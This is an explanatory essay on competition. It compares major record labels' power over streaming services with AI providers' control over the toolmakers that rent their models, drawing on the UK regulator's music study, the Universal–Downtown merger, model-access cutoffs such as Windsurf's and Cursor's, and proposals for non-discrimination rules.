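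These newcomers barely changed the majors' share of UK listening, which was 76% in 2015, 79% in 2017 and 75% in 2021. Only two independents, BMG and Beggars, had more than 1%, and neither reached 3%. The chart data behind these figures omit many rarely played tracks, so the true share of self-releasing artists is probably somewhat higher. Still, one do-it-yourself distributor told the regulator that 99% of its clients earned less than $200 a year from streaming.

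New artists also compete with old records. Music more than a year old made up 86% of UK streams in 2021, up from 76% in 2017, and the majors had 76% of those older streams. An established hit costs its label little to keep selling, and the income helps pay for advances and worldwide marketing that small labels can't match. A new singer can use DistroKid to get onto the same service as Universal's stars, but without Universal's marketing budget.

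### What listeners pay

Spotify introduced its £9.99 monthly plan in the UK in 2009 and still charged £9.99 in 2021. After inflation, the price had fallen by 22%. Streaming services told the regulator that they were wary of raising it because of competition and because customers had got used to £9.99.

In the simplest model of three must-have sellers, listeners pay more than they would to a monopolist. A falling price doesn't disprove this, because the price could have started too high. But the labels had good reasons to want a cheap subscription. UK recorded-music revenue fell by about 60%, adjusted for inflation, between 2001 and 2015, as illegal file sharing spread and CD sales collapsed. A subscription had to attract people who could get music for free.

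Prices have since gone up. Spotify's UK individual plan rose from £11.99 to £12.99 in November 2025 (PPC Land, *Spotify raises UK premium subscriptions to £12.99 in November billing cycle*), and its US price rose from $11.99 to $12.99 in February 2026 (Music Business Worldwide, *Spotify hikes price for Premium subscribers in the US, other markets*).

The new UK price of £12.99 is 30% higher than £9.99, but it is probably still lower in real terms than the original price. The £9.99 price fell 22% in real terms between 2009 and 2021, so £9.99 in 2009 was worth about £12.80 in 2021 money. General inflation of 2% between 2021 and late 2025 would have been enough to make £12.99 lower than the original price in real terms, and actual inflation was far higher. It is less clear whether subscribers pay more in real terms than they did in 2021. Some existing subscribers can move to a £10.99 plan without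 audiobooks, according to Money to the Masses' *Spotify hikes prices again*.

The UK regulator had warned that prices might rise once the services ran out of new customers. Annual growth in paying users slowed from 4.7 million in 2018 to about 2 million in 2021. Labels had supported low prices while they brought in new subscribers, but might later prefer to demand a higher minimum fee for each existing subscriber. The recent price increases fit this prediction, but a simpler explanation is that Spotify wanted to make a profit. We would need to see the new licences to know how much of the extra money the majors asked for.

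### Did the majors make too much money?

The regulator checked whether the majors were making unusually high profits by comparing their return on capital with their cost of capital. Return on capital is a company's annual profit, before interest and tax, divided by the value of the assets it uses to make that profit (minus its short-term debts). Cost of capital is the return that investors and lenders require, and the majors used an average of 9% when making decisions. At that rate, a label with £100 million of capital would need to earn about £9 million a year. Earning far more than that year after year could be a sign of weak competition.

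The regulator published profit figures only as broad ranges. Sony's UK recording business earned less than 10% in every year from 2017 to 2021, while Warner's earned between 10% and 20%. The average of the two was above 10% from 2019 on. The regulator described this as a healthy level of profit but found no evidence that profits were substantially and persistently above the cost of capital.

This is weak evidence about the majors as a group because it leaves out Universal, the largest major, whose low asset valuations would have distorted the result. For example, a £10 million profit is a 10% return on assets valued at £100 million, but a 100% return if the same assets are valued at £10 million.

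The numbers for the other two companies also have problems. Warner's costs didn't include its full share of central overheads, which probably made its return look too high. Both companies' accounts covered CDs and other income as well as streaming. Most of their assets are things like copyrights, which are hard to value.

When a label buys copyrights, high profits can also look like ordinary returns. Suppose a catalogue cost £50 million to create and earns £10 million a year, a return of 20%. If another label buys it for £110 million, the same £10 million becomes a return of about 9%. The music earns as much as before, but the seller has already collected the excess profit through the sale price. The regulator did not revalue the majors' assets to correct for this kind of effect, and it accepted that it couldn't rule out excess profits.

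### Better contracts for some artists

The regulator also collected the terms of every contract the majors signed with artists new to the label in four separate years. The table compares the first and last of those years for contracts covering more than one track.

| New multi-track contracts with the majors | 2012 | 2021 |
|---|---|---|
| Average royalty rate | 19.7% | 23.3% |
| Average minimum number of albums or EPs | 3.8 | 3.0 |
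| Contracts in which the label owns the copyright forever | 66.0% | 26.4% |
| Average years the label keeps the copyright after the contract ends | 50.4 | 30.0 |
| Average advance, in 2021 prices | £147,500 | £153,200 |
| Number of contracts | 150 | 110 |

Artists got a larger share of the revenue, made shorter commitments and were more likely to get their copyrights back, without giving up any of their advance. This is good evidence that labels were competing harder for at least some artists. The majors' internal documents also support this. One described competition between them as "fierce" and said that streaming data had led to more bidding wars, because every label could see which unsigned artists were taking off.

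The averages may exaggerate the improvement. The table leaves out single-track deals, and the majors signed 8 of these with new artists in 2012 but 109 in 2021. If labels had started offering single-track deals to artists they were less sure about, the remaining album deals would have gone to stronger artists, who can demand better terms. The averages would then have improved even if nobody got a better deal than a similar artist would have had in 2012. Another major wrote in a strategy document that it was finding "smaller deals proving easier to hold our traditional terms on".

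Higher royalties on new contracts take years to affect artists' pay overall. The average royalty rate on UK streaming for all UK artists signed to majors rose only from 25.0% in 2017 to 26.3% in 2021. Their average annual earnings from UK streaming, adjusted for inflation and before deductions for advances, rose from £1,762 to £2,158.

Even that average describes very few people. In 2021, the majors' UK artists earned £47.2 million from UK streaming, and 387 of them earned £38.6 million of it. The other 21,500 or so averaged about £400 each.

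The majors' spending on artists roughly kept pace with their revenue. Between 2012 and 2021, their spending on finding, signing and recording artists rose from £103 million to £235 million after inflation, while marketing spending fell from £123 million to £95 million. Together, these costs fell from 26% of revenue to 24%. The BPI, the trade body for UK record labels, attributed much of the fall in marketing spending to a switch from television advertising to cheaper online campaigns.

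### Who gets noticed

IMPALA, which represents independent music companies in Europe, told the regulator that the majors' bargaining power helped their music dominate playlists. The #BrokenRecord campaign, which wants musicians to earn more from streaming, asked the regulator to investigate whether playlist editors favoured the majors.

The regulator concluded that independents did not appear to be under-represented on the main new-release playlists, because they accounted for 30% to 45% of the tracks on those playlists and 25% of all UK streams.

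That comparison is a bit too favourable because it sets new releases against all listening, which is mostly to older music. The regulator's other figures allow a rough correction. Of every 100 UK streams in 2021, 14 were of newer music. The majors had 75 of the 100, and about 65 of those were of older recordings, so they had about 10 of the 14 newer-music streams. Independents had the other 4 or so, roughly 30%, though rounding could move this by several points. On this measure, independents' share of playlist tracks was about the same as their share of new-music listening on some services and larger on others.

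The playlist figures also count every track equally, even though a song at the top of a playlist probably gets more plays than one near the bottom. And the services chose which playlists to report. Independents also had a smaller share of the tracks on more popular playlists. Daniel Antal, Amelia Fletcher and Peter Ormosi found that the majors had 81% of the tracks on Spotify's 100 biggest playlists in 2020, 77% on the top 1,000 and 65% on the top 100,000. The majors' share of all UK streams that year was 76%, so even the 81% could simply mean that the biggest playlists contain the biggest hits.

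Playlists are also only one way to find music. In a UK survey, 22% of people said they typically got recommendations from streaming services, compared with 39% from the radio, 31% from friends and family and 25% from social media. Independents seem to have a fair chance of getting onto new-music playlists, but a major can promote its artists through many other channels, and with far more money.

### Market failure or too many songs?

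In July 2021, a UK parliamentary committee called for a "complete reset" of streaming and said that even successful artists saw "pitiful returns", according to WiredGov's *MPs call for a ‘complete reset’ of music streaming* (2021). The committee wanted performers to have a legal right to a fairer share of the revenue. Music Week's *'Streaming needs a complete reset'* reported that the committee also blamed "fundamental, structural problems within the recorded music industry" and asked for an inquiry into the major labels' dominance.

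This led to the Competition and Markets Authority's study. In July 2022 the Authority proposed not to follow it with a full market investigation, which can end in orders to change contracts or break up companies. Of the 75 responses to this proposal, 50 opposed it and 5, including one from each of the majors, supported it.

By the end of its study, the regulator had reasonable grounds to suspect that competition wasn't working properly in all four of the markets it examined:

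- recordings supplied to streaming services
- streaming services supplied to listeners
- record companies' services to artists
- publishers' services to songwriters.

That allowed it to begin a full investigation but didn't require it to. It declined because it thought the suspected problems were too small to justify one and that changes to competition probably wouldn't fix what musicians were complaining about.

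It blamed low earnings mainly on the number of artists and the way people listen. The number of artists streamed in the UK grew by 69% from 2015 to 2020, while recorded-music revenue grew by only 47%, after inflation, from 2015 to 2021. The top 1% of artists also get more than three-quarters of streams. Labels can't easily tell which newcomers will join that group, so they compete hard for artists who already show signs of success and make few offers to the rest. One or two more major labels would probably bid for the same promising artists.

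The majors' own figures support this argument. If the majors had doubled every UK artist's royalty rate in 2021, the average artist outside the top 387 would have earned about £400 more from UK streaming that year. Foreign streams might have added at least as much again, but that still wouldn't have been enough to live on. The artists who were already the best paid would have gained the most.

The terms may still be unfair, and a higher royalty rate would matter to artists in the middle, such as a musician who earns £20,000 a year from streaming. The regulator thought that changes to copyright law, such as limiting how long a label can keep an artist's recordings, might do more for artists than increasing competition. But it warned that labels might respond by investing less in new artists, and it left the decision to the government.

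The two sides then described the regulator's conclusions very differently. The BPI, the labels' trade body, welcomed a report that "confirms that the streaming market is competitive" (*In response to the Competition & Markets Authority final report*). That goes too far, since the regulator had found weak price competition between the majors and said it wasn't giving the market a "clean bill of health".

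Merck Mercuriadis, the founder of Hipgnosis, criticized the regulator for not using its powers to fix the problems it had identified, according to Music Business Worldwide's *Record labels welcome UK competition authority report on streaming*. Davies (2022), in *Ivors Academy response to the consultation*, had complained that the regulator's early findings were strongly worded but based on "relatively limited evidence". This is a reasonable objection to the profit analysis, but a weaker one to the argument about the number of artists, which doesn't depend on Universal's accounts. After the final report, Davies accepted that consumers had "never had it so good" but said that streaming rewarded few music creators. The regulator's figures are consistent with both claims.

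### Universal buys Downtown

In December 2024, Universal agreed to pay $775 million for Downtown, an American company that helps independents distribute their music. Downtown had more than 5,000 business clients and served over 4 million creators, according to Music Business Worldwide's *Done Deal*. It owned services that musicians use to avoid signing with a company like Universal, including CD Baby, which distributes self-releasing artists, and FUGA, which distributes independent labels.

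Universal's purchase of Downtown was too small for the European Commission to review automatically, but the Netherlands asked it to and Austria joined the request, so it assessed the effects in those two countries. The Commission concluded in *Commission approves UMG's acquisition of Downtown, subject to conditions* (2026) that customers would still have plenty of alternatives, including Sony, Warner, Believe and DistroKid. It found that artists and labels were already switching between distributors and that this was "neither costly nor time-consuming". It also found that the companies' combined market shares were moderate and that the purchase wouldn't significantly strengthen Universal in negotiations with streaming services.

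The Commission objected to Universal owning Curve, Downtown's software for calculating royalties. Curve's clients include independent labels such as Defected and Epitaph, according to Music Business Worldwide's *Universal sells Curve Royalty Systems to Merlin and Matt Spetzler’s Jamen Capital*. The software needs information about each artist's income and contract to calculate what the label owes them.

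Suppose a small label pays a singer 25% of her streaming revenue, and its records on Curve show that this revenue has doubled in six months. If Universal could see those records, it could work out that she would still be profitable at 35% and make her an offer when her contract was about to end. The Commission found that Universal would have the ability and incentive to look at rivals' data, and that this would make it harder for those rivals to compete. Toolmakers worry similarly about AI providers that process their customers' requests.

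The Commission approved the deal in February 2026 on condition that Universal sell all of Curve, including its customer contracts, staff and source code. Music Business Worldwide's *Done deal* reports that Universal completed its purchase of Downtown that month and has since sold Curve to Merlin, which negotiates for independents, and the investment firm Jamen Capital. IMPALA welcomed the sale, according to Interspace Music's *Universal Music Group Sells Curve Royalty Systems to Merlin and Jamen Capital*.

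But IMPALA had wanted the Commission to block the whole purchase, mainly because independents would have to rely on a competitor to deliver their music. Its chair, Dario Draštata, said that "independent labels and artists should not depend on their competitors for access". IMPALA also disputed that Curve was the only part of Downtown with sensitive data. The Commission considered the information on Downtown's other systems either public or unrelated to rivals' commercial terms. But Complete Music Update points out that FUGA tracks which of its client labels' releases are gaining listeners, where and how quickly. Seeing a song take off a week before everyone else might help a major find artists to sign.

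Switching distributors is also harder for some customers than the Commission's description suggests. A singer who wants to leave CD Baby can release her next single through DistroKid. A label with thousands of recordings on FUGA can't leave its back catalogue behind, because older music gets most of the streams. It has to arrange for the old distributor to take the recordings down and the new one to deliver them again, without losing play counts or places on playlists. Its contract may also prevent it from leaving for some time. IMPALA asked Universal to let clients leave quickly and without exit fees.

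Complete Music Update also argues that the UK regulator's report contradicts the Commission's finding about negotiations with streaming services. It attributes the majors' power to special clauses in their licences, which would now cover Downtown's music too. But the regulator thought these clauses mattered much less than the services' need for the majors' music. Adding millions of songs, most of which few people play, probably doesn't make a threat by Universal to withdraw its catalogue much more serious.

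Some of Downtown's clients might even earn more per stream under Universal's licences. Independent labels outside the deal wouldn't get that benefit and would have to compete with a larger Universal to sign and promote artists.

### A cheap way around the majors

Self-releasing artists have some protection from the majors because distribution is cheap and several companies offer it. If Universal doubled CD Baby's fees or started rejecting certain kinds of music, a singer could go to DistroKid and reach the same listeners. This protection would weaken if the majors bought most of the other distributors, or if streaming services, which now accept nearly everything, became more selective.

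A creative toolmaker would have similar protection from the largest AI providers if it could get a good enough model elsewhere at an affordable price and still reach its customers. As in music, this would keep it in the market but wouldn't guarantee that it made money.

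## What changes when a model is rented and not copied

When a label licenses an album to Spotify, Spotify receives sound files that it can store and play. A toolmaker that rents an AI model receives an account and a key, a kind of password that its software sends with every request. The model stays on the provider's servers. If the provider cancels the key, the toolmaker keeps its own software and the answers it has already received, but it can't get new answers.

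| | Recording on a streaming service | Model under hosted access | Open-weight model |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the buyer receives | A sound file | Answers to its requests | The model's weights |
| Who holds a working copy | Every service with a licence | The provider, and any cloud company it allows to run the model | Anyone who has downloaded it |
| What survives a cut-off | Nothing the service may lawfully play | Past answers and the toolmaker's own software | The copy itself |
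| What the supplier sees | Reports of how often people play each track | Every request, unless a contract limits this | Nothing, if the toolmaker runs the model itself |
| Whether the product changes | Rarely | Whenever the provider updates or retires the model | Only when the toolmaker changes it |
| Whether some buyers get a better version | Rarely, apart from sound quality | Yes, if the provider chooses | Not of the published model |

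A streamed song is hosted too. Spotify's subscribers don't own the music they play, and a label can withdraw it, as Universal did from TikTok in 2024. A service that loses its licence may still have the files, but it can't lawfully play them, so it is in much the same position as a toolmaker whose AI provider has cancelled its API key.

The main difference is that an AI provider can keep its strongest model to itself or sell it only to chosen partners. Universal, by contrast, supplies the same recording of a Taylor Swift song to Spotify, Apple Music and Amazon, and has no better version to save for a favoured service.

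The provider also learns more about its customers' business than a label does from counts of how many times people played a song. An AI provider's servers have to process everything in a request, which for the film-maker's editing program includes the transcript of her interview. A provider that wanted to launch its own editing program could learn a lot from such requests, much as Universal could have learned about rival labels from Curve's royalty data.

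### Waiting for the next model

Most listening is to old music, so a service that kept its catalogue but got no new releases would still have most of what people play. AI models lose their appeal much faster, so a toolmaker needs the next model as well as the current one. A provider can hurt a toolmaker just by making it wait for the next model.

When Anthropic released its Claude 4 models in 2025, Windsurf, a coding assistant, couldn't offer them through its own account. Its users had to open accounts with Anthropic and enter their own keys, while Cursor, a competing assistant, offered easier access. The American Bazaar reported that Ronald Mannak, a developer who had been a Windsurf customer since late 2024, switched to Cursor to use Claude 4 more easily. He is only one customer, but other users also complained.

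Ramzanali and Rajan (2026) argue in *AI Neutrality*, a policy proposal from Vanderbilt University, that even brief leads can do lasting damage. They describe a possible "serial monopoly", in which a provider has monopoly power only for the months after a major release. If a provider released a new model every six months and gave its own editing tool a two-month head start each time, other toolmakers would eventually get every model but would be behind for a third of the year.

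Whether such leads compound into lasting control is less certain, given how quickly OpenAI lost its early lead in sales to businesses.

Some customers also get a model before others. In August 2026 OpenAI said that Cursor wouldn't get an upcoming model called Astra. In December it promised to expand access to "more developers and businesses", which implies that some had been waiting while others used it. Toolmakers generally can't tell whether a provider's own applications run on better models than the ones they can buy.

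Customers can also lose access to a hosted model for reasons unrelated to competition. In June 2026, Anthropic suspended customers' access to its latest models three days after releasing them, following a government order, according to The Information's *Anthropic Blindsides Its Business Partners*.

A developer can't switch off copies of an open-weight model that other people have downloaded. This protects toolmakers, but it is a drawback if someone finds a dangerous way to use the model. The protection also covers only the version toolmakers have, because the developer might not publish the next one. Some open-weight models also come with conditions. Ramzanali and Rajan note that Meta requires heavy users of its Llama models to sign a licence, whose terms could in theory be worse for some customers than for others.

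### Windsurf, OpenAI and xAI

By April 2025 Windsurf had revenue of $100 million a year, and OpenAI was negotiating to buy it for about $3 billion. In early May, the press reported that they had agreed on a deal. About a month later, Anthropic told Windsurf it was cutting off nearly all of its direct supply of Claude 3.5 Sonnet and two versions of Claude 3.7 Sonnet.

Windsurf, which Cognition later bought, said in *Statement on Anthropic Model Availability* (Cognition, 2025) that it had less than a week's notice and had always been willing to pay. It could still get some Claude capacity from other companies that run the models, but not enough to meet demand. So it stopped giving free users direct access to Claude and cut the price of using Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro by a quarter, which steered some of them towards a different supplier.

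Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, confirmed that Anthropic cut Windsurf's access to Claude mainly because OpenAI was reportedly buying Windsurf. He thought it would be "odd" for Anthropic to sell its models to OpenAI, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic cuts Claude access for Windsurf after OpenAI's $3B takeover news* (2025). He also said Anthropic was short of computing power and wanted to use what it had for lasting partnerships. A shortage explains why Anthropic might turn a customer away, but not why it chose Windsurf. Windsurf also competed with Anthropic's own coding tool, Claude Code, although Kaplan didn't give that as a reason.

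OpenAI's purchase then fell through. Google hired Windsurf's chief executive and other key staff in a $2.4 billion deal, and Cognition bought the rest of the company. By July 16, two days after news of Cognition's purchase, Windsurf's paying users had direct access to Claude Sonnet 4. The timing fits Kaplan's explanation, since OpenAI was no longer the likely owner.

On August 1, 2025, Anthropic announced that it had revoked OpenAI's access to Claude. Its spokesperson said OpenAI's technical staff had broken Anthropic's terms by using Claude Code ahead of the launch of GPT-5. OpenAI replied that companies across the industry test each other's systems to measure progress and improve safety. *Claude API Controversy* (Crouse, 2025) reported that Anthropic said it would still allow access for those two purposes. Both accounts may be partly true, since using a rival's tool to write code is different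 from testing it against your own.

The third case went further because Anthropic blocked a customer of its customer. In January 2026, staff at Elon Musk's AI company xAI found that Claude had stopped working for them in Cursor. VentureBeat's *Anthropic cracks down on unauthorized Claude usage by third party harnesses* reports that xAI co-founder Tony Wu told them Cursor had called this a new policy for all of Anthropic's "major competitors". In music, the nearest equivalent would be Universal telling Spotify to block subscribers who work at Sony.

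Sherwood News' *Anthropic cuts off xAI's access to its models for coding* quotes Wu, who expected the block to make xAI less productive but also to push it to develop its own coding products. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has admitted that the company is "not perfectly good at preventing" other companies from using its models internally.

All three cases involved a company that trained frontier models or seemed about to belong to one. None involved an ordinary maker of creative tools. Windsurf comes closest, and it lost access because of who might buy it. This suggests that a successful toolmaker may have to consider its suppliers' reactions before accepting an offer to buy the company.

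### What the terms of service forbid

Brookings reports that Anthropic's commercial terms forbid customers to use its services to "build a competing product or service" without its approval. Google forbids customers to use its services "to develop models that compete with the Services". OpenAI forbids using its models' output "to develop models that compete with OpenAI".

Brookings says that Anthropic, Google and OpenAI all have an explicit policy allowing them to disconnect competing application developers. The passages it quotes support this for Anthropic, but the ones from Google and OpenAI only cover competing models. A company that builds a video editor on an OpenAI model isn't developing a model, so it wouldn't break that rule. But Anthropic could decide that any coding assistant built on Claude competes with Claude Code.

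Anthropic kept supplying Claude to Cursor, which relied heavily on it while competing with Claude Code. Anthropic's rule on competitors therefore lets the company choose which ones to supply, and a toolmaker can't tell from the wording whether it will keep its access.

The rules about models make sense because a company can train its own model on the answers it buys from another, a technique known as distillation, and so build a replacement for the model it rents. Spotify can't produce a substitute for a Universal song by streaming it. A few of the majors' licences do give them a milder protection of the same kind, by letting them propose new terms if a streaming service signs too many artists of its own.

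### Cursor becomes Grok Build

SpaceX absorbed xAI in February 2026 and completed its $60 billion purchase of Cursor on August 14. Cursor's new owner had its own family of models, Grok. Cursor was already offering Grok 4.5, which it had built with SpaceX's AI business in July, according to *OpenAI to stop supplying models to Cursor after SpaceX acquisition* (Constantin, 2026).

On August 28, OpenAI gave notice that it would stop supplying Cursor on November 12. OpenAI's *Our decision on Cursor following its acquisition by SpaceX* explained that the company couldn't be confident SpaceX would respect its terms. It gave two examples:

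- Twitter, now part of SpaceX, had broken its contract with OpenAI after Musk bought it.
- Musk had admitted under oath that xAI violated OpenAI's terms. The admission concerned distillation.

OpenAI said that more capable models such as Astra gave it greater responsibility for how customers used them. Under its contract with Cursor, OpenAI had a limited time to cancel after a change of owner.

IDC (2026), a market research company, saw the decision to remove OpenAI's models from Cursor's standard menu as a competitive move. It would strengthen Codex, OpenAI's own coding tool, because developers would have one fewer convenient place to use those models. OpenAI's distrust of Musk may well have been genuine, but the decision would have helped Codex either way.

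Anthropic did the opposite with Cursor. The State of AI reports that within hours, Anthropic co-founder Tom Brown said the company would provide more computing power for Claude in Cursor. Kaplan's argument about Windsurf would have applied here too, since a competing model company now owned Cursor. Anthropic's willingness to supply a rival's tool seems to depend more on the commercial situation than on any fixed principle.

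OpenAI extended the November deadline when it arrived, and on December 2 it announced a new agreement. SpaceX had renamed Cursor to Grok Build that week, and the tool offers the whole GPT-6 family, including Astra. The agreement also adds protections around how customers can use OpenAI's models and their outputs, according to Constantin's *OpenAI reverses Cursor cutoff and keeps its models in SpaceX’s Grok Build* (2026). Reuters' *OpenAI Reverses Plan To Cut SpaceX-Owned Grok Build Access To Its Models* (2026) also reported the reversal.

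Cursor's users never lost the OpenAI models they already had, but OpenAI came out of the dispute with stronger protections. A supplier may therefore gain something by threatening a cut-off even if it never carries it out. The dispute between Universal and TikTok also ended in a new agreement after about three months, though TikTok lost the music in the meantime.

Cursor was in an unusually strong position. It had an owner with its own models, a promise of more capacity from Anthropic, and a contract that gave it eleven weeks' notice, compared with less than one week for Windsurf. A small company making video tools would be unlikely to have any of these.

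### When it pays to refuse a customer

A supplier that turns away a paying customer normally loses money. That changes if it also sells a product that competes with the customer's.

Suppose 1,000 people use an independent video editor that costs £15 a month. Its maker pays an AI provider £6 a month for each user, and the computing costs the provider £3 per user, so the provider makes £3,000 a month. The provider also sells its own editor at £15 a month and makes £12 on each user. It would make more money by cutting off the independent editor if more than 250 of the 1,000 users moved to its own product, because 250 × £12 = £3,000.

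In general, the share of users who have to move is

profit per user from supplying the rival tool ÷ profit per user from the provider's own tool

which here is 3 ÷ 12, or 25%. If the independent editor can replace the model and keep its customers, almost nobody moves and the refusal costs the provider £3,000 a month. A record company that doesn't run a streaming service has no second profit to gain, although it may still withdraw its music to get a higher fee.

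A provider loses much less by refusing a customer when computing power is short. If it could sell the same computing to another customer for the same £6, it would lose nothing by turning the editor away. Each user who then moved to the provider's own editor would bring it an extra £9, which is the £12 profit minus the £3 it could have made by selling that computing elsewhere. Labels don't face this shortage, because the streaming service provides the equipment for each extra play. Anthropic's two explanations for cutting off Windsurf therefore fit together quite well, because a provider that is short of capacity has to turn someone away, and a competitor's future subsidiary is an obvious choice.

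A provider can also favour its own product without refusing anyone. It could charge rivals more, answer their requests more slowly or give them new models late. Ramzanali and Rajan call this a knob and point out that it is harder to detect than a kill switch. Their best evidence comes from elsewhere in the industry. The US Federal Trade Commission found that a large cloud company had given an AI provider it had partnered with priority over a start-up for access to scarce chips.

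Investments create a similar conflict. OpenAI's start-up fund has invested in Harvey, which makes tools for lawyers and uses OpenAI's models. OpenAI therefore has a reason to favor Harvey over other legal start-ups, but Ramzanali and Rajan don't show that it has done so.

Such conflicts are becoming more common because providers keep moving into applications. In February 2026 Anthropic released specialized tools for legal and financial work, and shares in the information companies RELX and Thomson Reuters fell. *To unleash AI innovation, stop model providers from picking the winners* (Ramzanali and Wheeler, 2026) reports that OpenAI has been buying application developers in coding, personal finance and health.

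Stucke and Ezrachi's *Antitrust & AI supply chains* describes a competitive AI industry as one with several rivals in each layer and no company working in more than one. By that standard, Google, OpenAI and Anthropic would all have to choose between models and applications. Brookings argues against banning companies from doing both because the providers often make good applications, especially for coding. Programmers gained a popular tool when Anthropic released Claude Code, so a strict separation would have a real drawback.

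### The duty to deal with rivals

US antitrust law offers toolmakers little help. Companies can generally choose their customers, and even a monopolist can often legally refuse to deal with a competitor.

Two Supreme Court cases show roughly where the limits are. In *Aspen Skiing* (1985), a company that owned three of the four ski mountains in Aspen, Colorado, withdrew from a joint ticket it had sold for years with the owner of the fourth. It refused to sell that owner lift tickets even at full price. The Court upheld a verdict against the company, partly because the company had given up sales without a convincing business reason.

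In *Verizon v. Trinko* (2004), the Court rejected a claim that Verizon had broken antitrust law by giving rival telephone companies poor access to its network. The justices worried that forcing companies to share what they have built would discourage them from building it, and that judges would end up setting prices and terms. The Court described *Aspen Skiing* as near the outer limit of what the law forbids.

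Windsurf's situation partly resembled *Aspen Skiing*, because Anthropic stopped selling to an existing customer that was willing to pay. But the ski company had monopoly power, which US courts rarely find in a company with less than half of a market. Menlo estimates that Anthropic receives less than half of business spending on models overall but more than half for coding, so a court's decision might depend on how it defined the market. Anthropic could also cite its shortage of computing power as a business reason for stopping.

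The European Union has stricter rules for the largest digital platforms. Its Digital Markets Act bars them from favouring their own products and from discriminating over access. Ramzanali and Wheeler think these rules would suit AI models, but by May 2026 the European Commission had decided not to extend them to generative AI.

### The Vanderbilt proposal

Ramzanali and Rajan want a law requiring AI providers to treat similar customers alike, even when a customer is the provider's own application or a company it has invested in. They compare this to the rules US lawmakers imposed on railroads and telephone companies, and to English innkeepers' duty, dating from at least the fourteenth century, to serve travellers on equal terms.

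Their sample law would ban unreasonable differences in price, speed, reliability and access to new versions. It would also stop a provider from:

- favouring its affiliates when computing power is scarce
- charging customers for switching to another model or using several at once
- using a toolmaker's private business information to compete with it
- bundling a model with products that it doesn't need in order to work.

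Providers would have to publish their prices and their reasons for refusing service. They could still charge more for faster service, as long as this wasn't a disguised way of discriminating.

The authors say Anthropic couldn't have cut off Windsurf under such a law. That isn't certain, because the law would protect only "similarly situated" customers. Anthropic would probably argue that a company about to join OpenAI isn't in the same situation as one that will stay independent. A court would have to decide whether a customer's likely owner counts as a relevant difference, and the sample text doesn't settle this.

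The effect on unreleased models is also unclear. If Anthropic ran Claude Code on a stronger model than it sold to other coding tools, it would probably break the rule on access to versions. A model it used only for its own research might well fall outside the rule, even if that research later gave Claude Code an advantage.

The sample text is too broad in places. Its definition of a foundation model covers almost any machine-learning software that turns inputs into outputs, and the text applies to providers of every size. A small company that trained its own captioning model and sold access to it together with a video editor might break the ban on bundling. A threshold based on revenue or market share would fix most of this.

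### Good reasons to say no

OpenAI said it left Cursor for security reasons, because it didn't trust the new owner, SpaceX, with a more capable model. The Vanderbilt proposal would let providers refuse companies controlled by foreign adversaries or listed as security risks, and act against fraud, illegal activity and security incidents. SpaceX doesn't obviously fit any of these exceptions. OpenAI was concerned that Cursor might break agreements as its sister companies had, and breaking a contract isn't necessarily illegal.

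Lawmakers could add an exception for customers with a record of breaking the rules, but a provider could abuse it by citing safety concerns that outsiders would find hard to check, especially when the evidence is confidential. One partial safeguard would be to compare how the provider treats similar customers that don't compete with it. If OpenAI refused Astra to a rival coding tool but sold it to a bank with worse security, its safety argument would look rather weak.

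The conflict over computing power is harder to resolve. Under the proposed law, a provider that ran short would have to share its capacity without favouring its own applications. This would protect toolmakers, but the provider pays for the computers and might build fewer of them if it couldn't use them first for its own products. The Supreme Court raised the same concern about telephone networks in *Trinko*. But outside customers also pay for computing power, so the provider would still have a reason to expand.

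Brookings supports a non-discrimination rule, but in March 2026 it thought Congress was unlikely to pass one given the political climate. The rule would matter most for toolmakers that can't easily replace their model.

### Access at a set price

Under the statutory licence for internet radio, a label can't refuse Pandora its recordings or insist on more than the official rate. No equivalent exists for AI models, and the Vanderbilt proposal wouldn't create one, because it requires equal treatment without limiting the price.

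Equal prices may not help much when the provider owns one of the competing tools. In the earlier example, suppose the provider raises its monthly charge per user from £6 to £14 for every video editor, including its own. The independent editor has only £1 left from each £15 subscription to cover its other costs. The provider's own editor also has £1 left in its accounts, but the extra £8 stays within the company. A court might still object because the sample law forbids "undue" advantages, but it would then have to work out what a fair charge was.

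Copying the radio licence would mean having a regulator set the price of access to models, which would be difficult. Radio rates last for five years, and a recording doesn't change in that time. A model could be out of date within months, so the regulator would have to keep deciding whether the latest version needed a new price. Each request also uses some of the provider's computing power, whereas an extra play of a song costs the label almost nothing. A law that gave every toolmaker a right to the newest model would need a rule for who waits when there isn't enough computing power to serve them all.

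## Whether one AI model can replace another

A streaming service needs all three major record labels, but a company that makes editing software can usually manage with any one good AI model. If the company can easily switch models, it has less need for a law guaranteeing access to the one it uses now.

Some AI models are much closer substitutes than others. The better the alternatives to a provider's model, the less the provider can charge for it and the less it can hurt a toolmaker by refusing to sell.

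### Three models and one customer

Suppose a toolmaker can choose between three models, worth $10, $8 and $7 to it per task. Each model costs its provider $1 per task to run, and the providers compete on price.

The second provider would go as low as $1, which would leave the toolmaker with $7. The best provider has to offer at least as good a deal, so the most it can charge is

running cost + (value of best model − value of second-best model) = $1 + ($10 − $8) = $3

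The same reasoning gives the price when some of the providers refuse to sell.

| Who refuses | Toolmaker buys | Price | Toolmaker keeps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody | Best model | $3 | $7 |
| Best provider | Second model | $2 | $6 |
| Best and second providers, and the third model is closed | Third model | $7 | $0 |
| Best and second providers, and the third model is open-weight | Third model | $1 | $6 |

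The last row assumes that several companies host the open-weight model and undercut one another until the price falls to the running cost.

When the best provider refuses to supply the toolmaker, the toolmaker loses $1 per task. The second-best model is worth $2 less per task, but the toolmaker had been paying $2 more for the best one, so the two differences cancel out. The $1 loss arises because the second provider now competes only with the third and can charge $2 instead of $1.

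If the two best providers merged, the toolmaker's only alternative would be the third model, and the price would rise from $3 to $4. Mergers between must-have suppliers lower prices instead.

The toolmaker also has competitors. If other editing programs can still buy the best model for $3, a program that has to use the second-best model is $1 per task worse off than they are. It might make up for that with a better design or by accepting a lower profit. The best provider's own editing program is a tougher rival, because it gets $10 of value from a model that costs $1 to run.

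### More sellers and lower prices

The number of developers of language models rose from 9 in January 2024 to 47 in April 2026, according to the OECD brief *Artificial Intelligence markets*. Because many of these developers are no threat to the leaders, the OECD also counted those whose models offered the best quality available at their price. Their number grew from 2 to 8 in three years. A model typically stays in this group for only a few months.

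Providers charge by the token, which is often a short word or part of a longer one. The OECD's quality-adjusted price index fell by nearly 80% between January 2024 and April 2026. A toolmaker's bill can still go up, because an AI agent working through a job in many steps uses far more tokens than a chatbot answering a question. If the price falls by 80% and the tool uses ten times as many tokens, the bill doubles.

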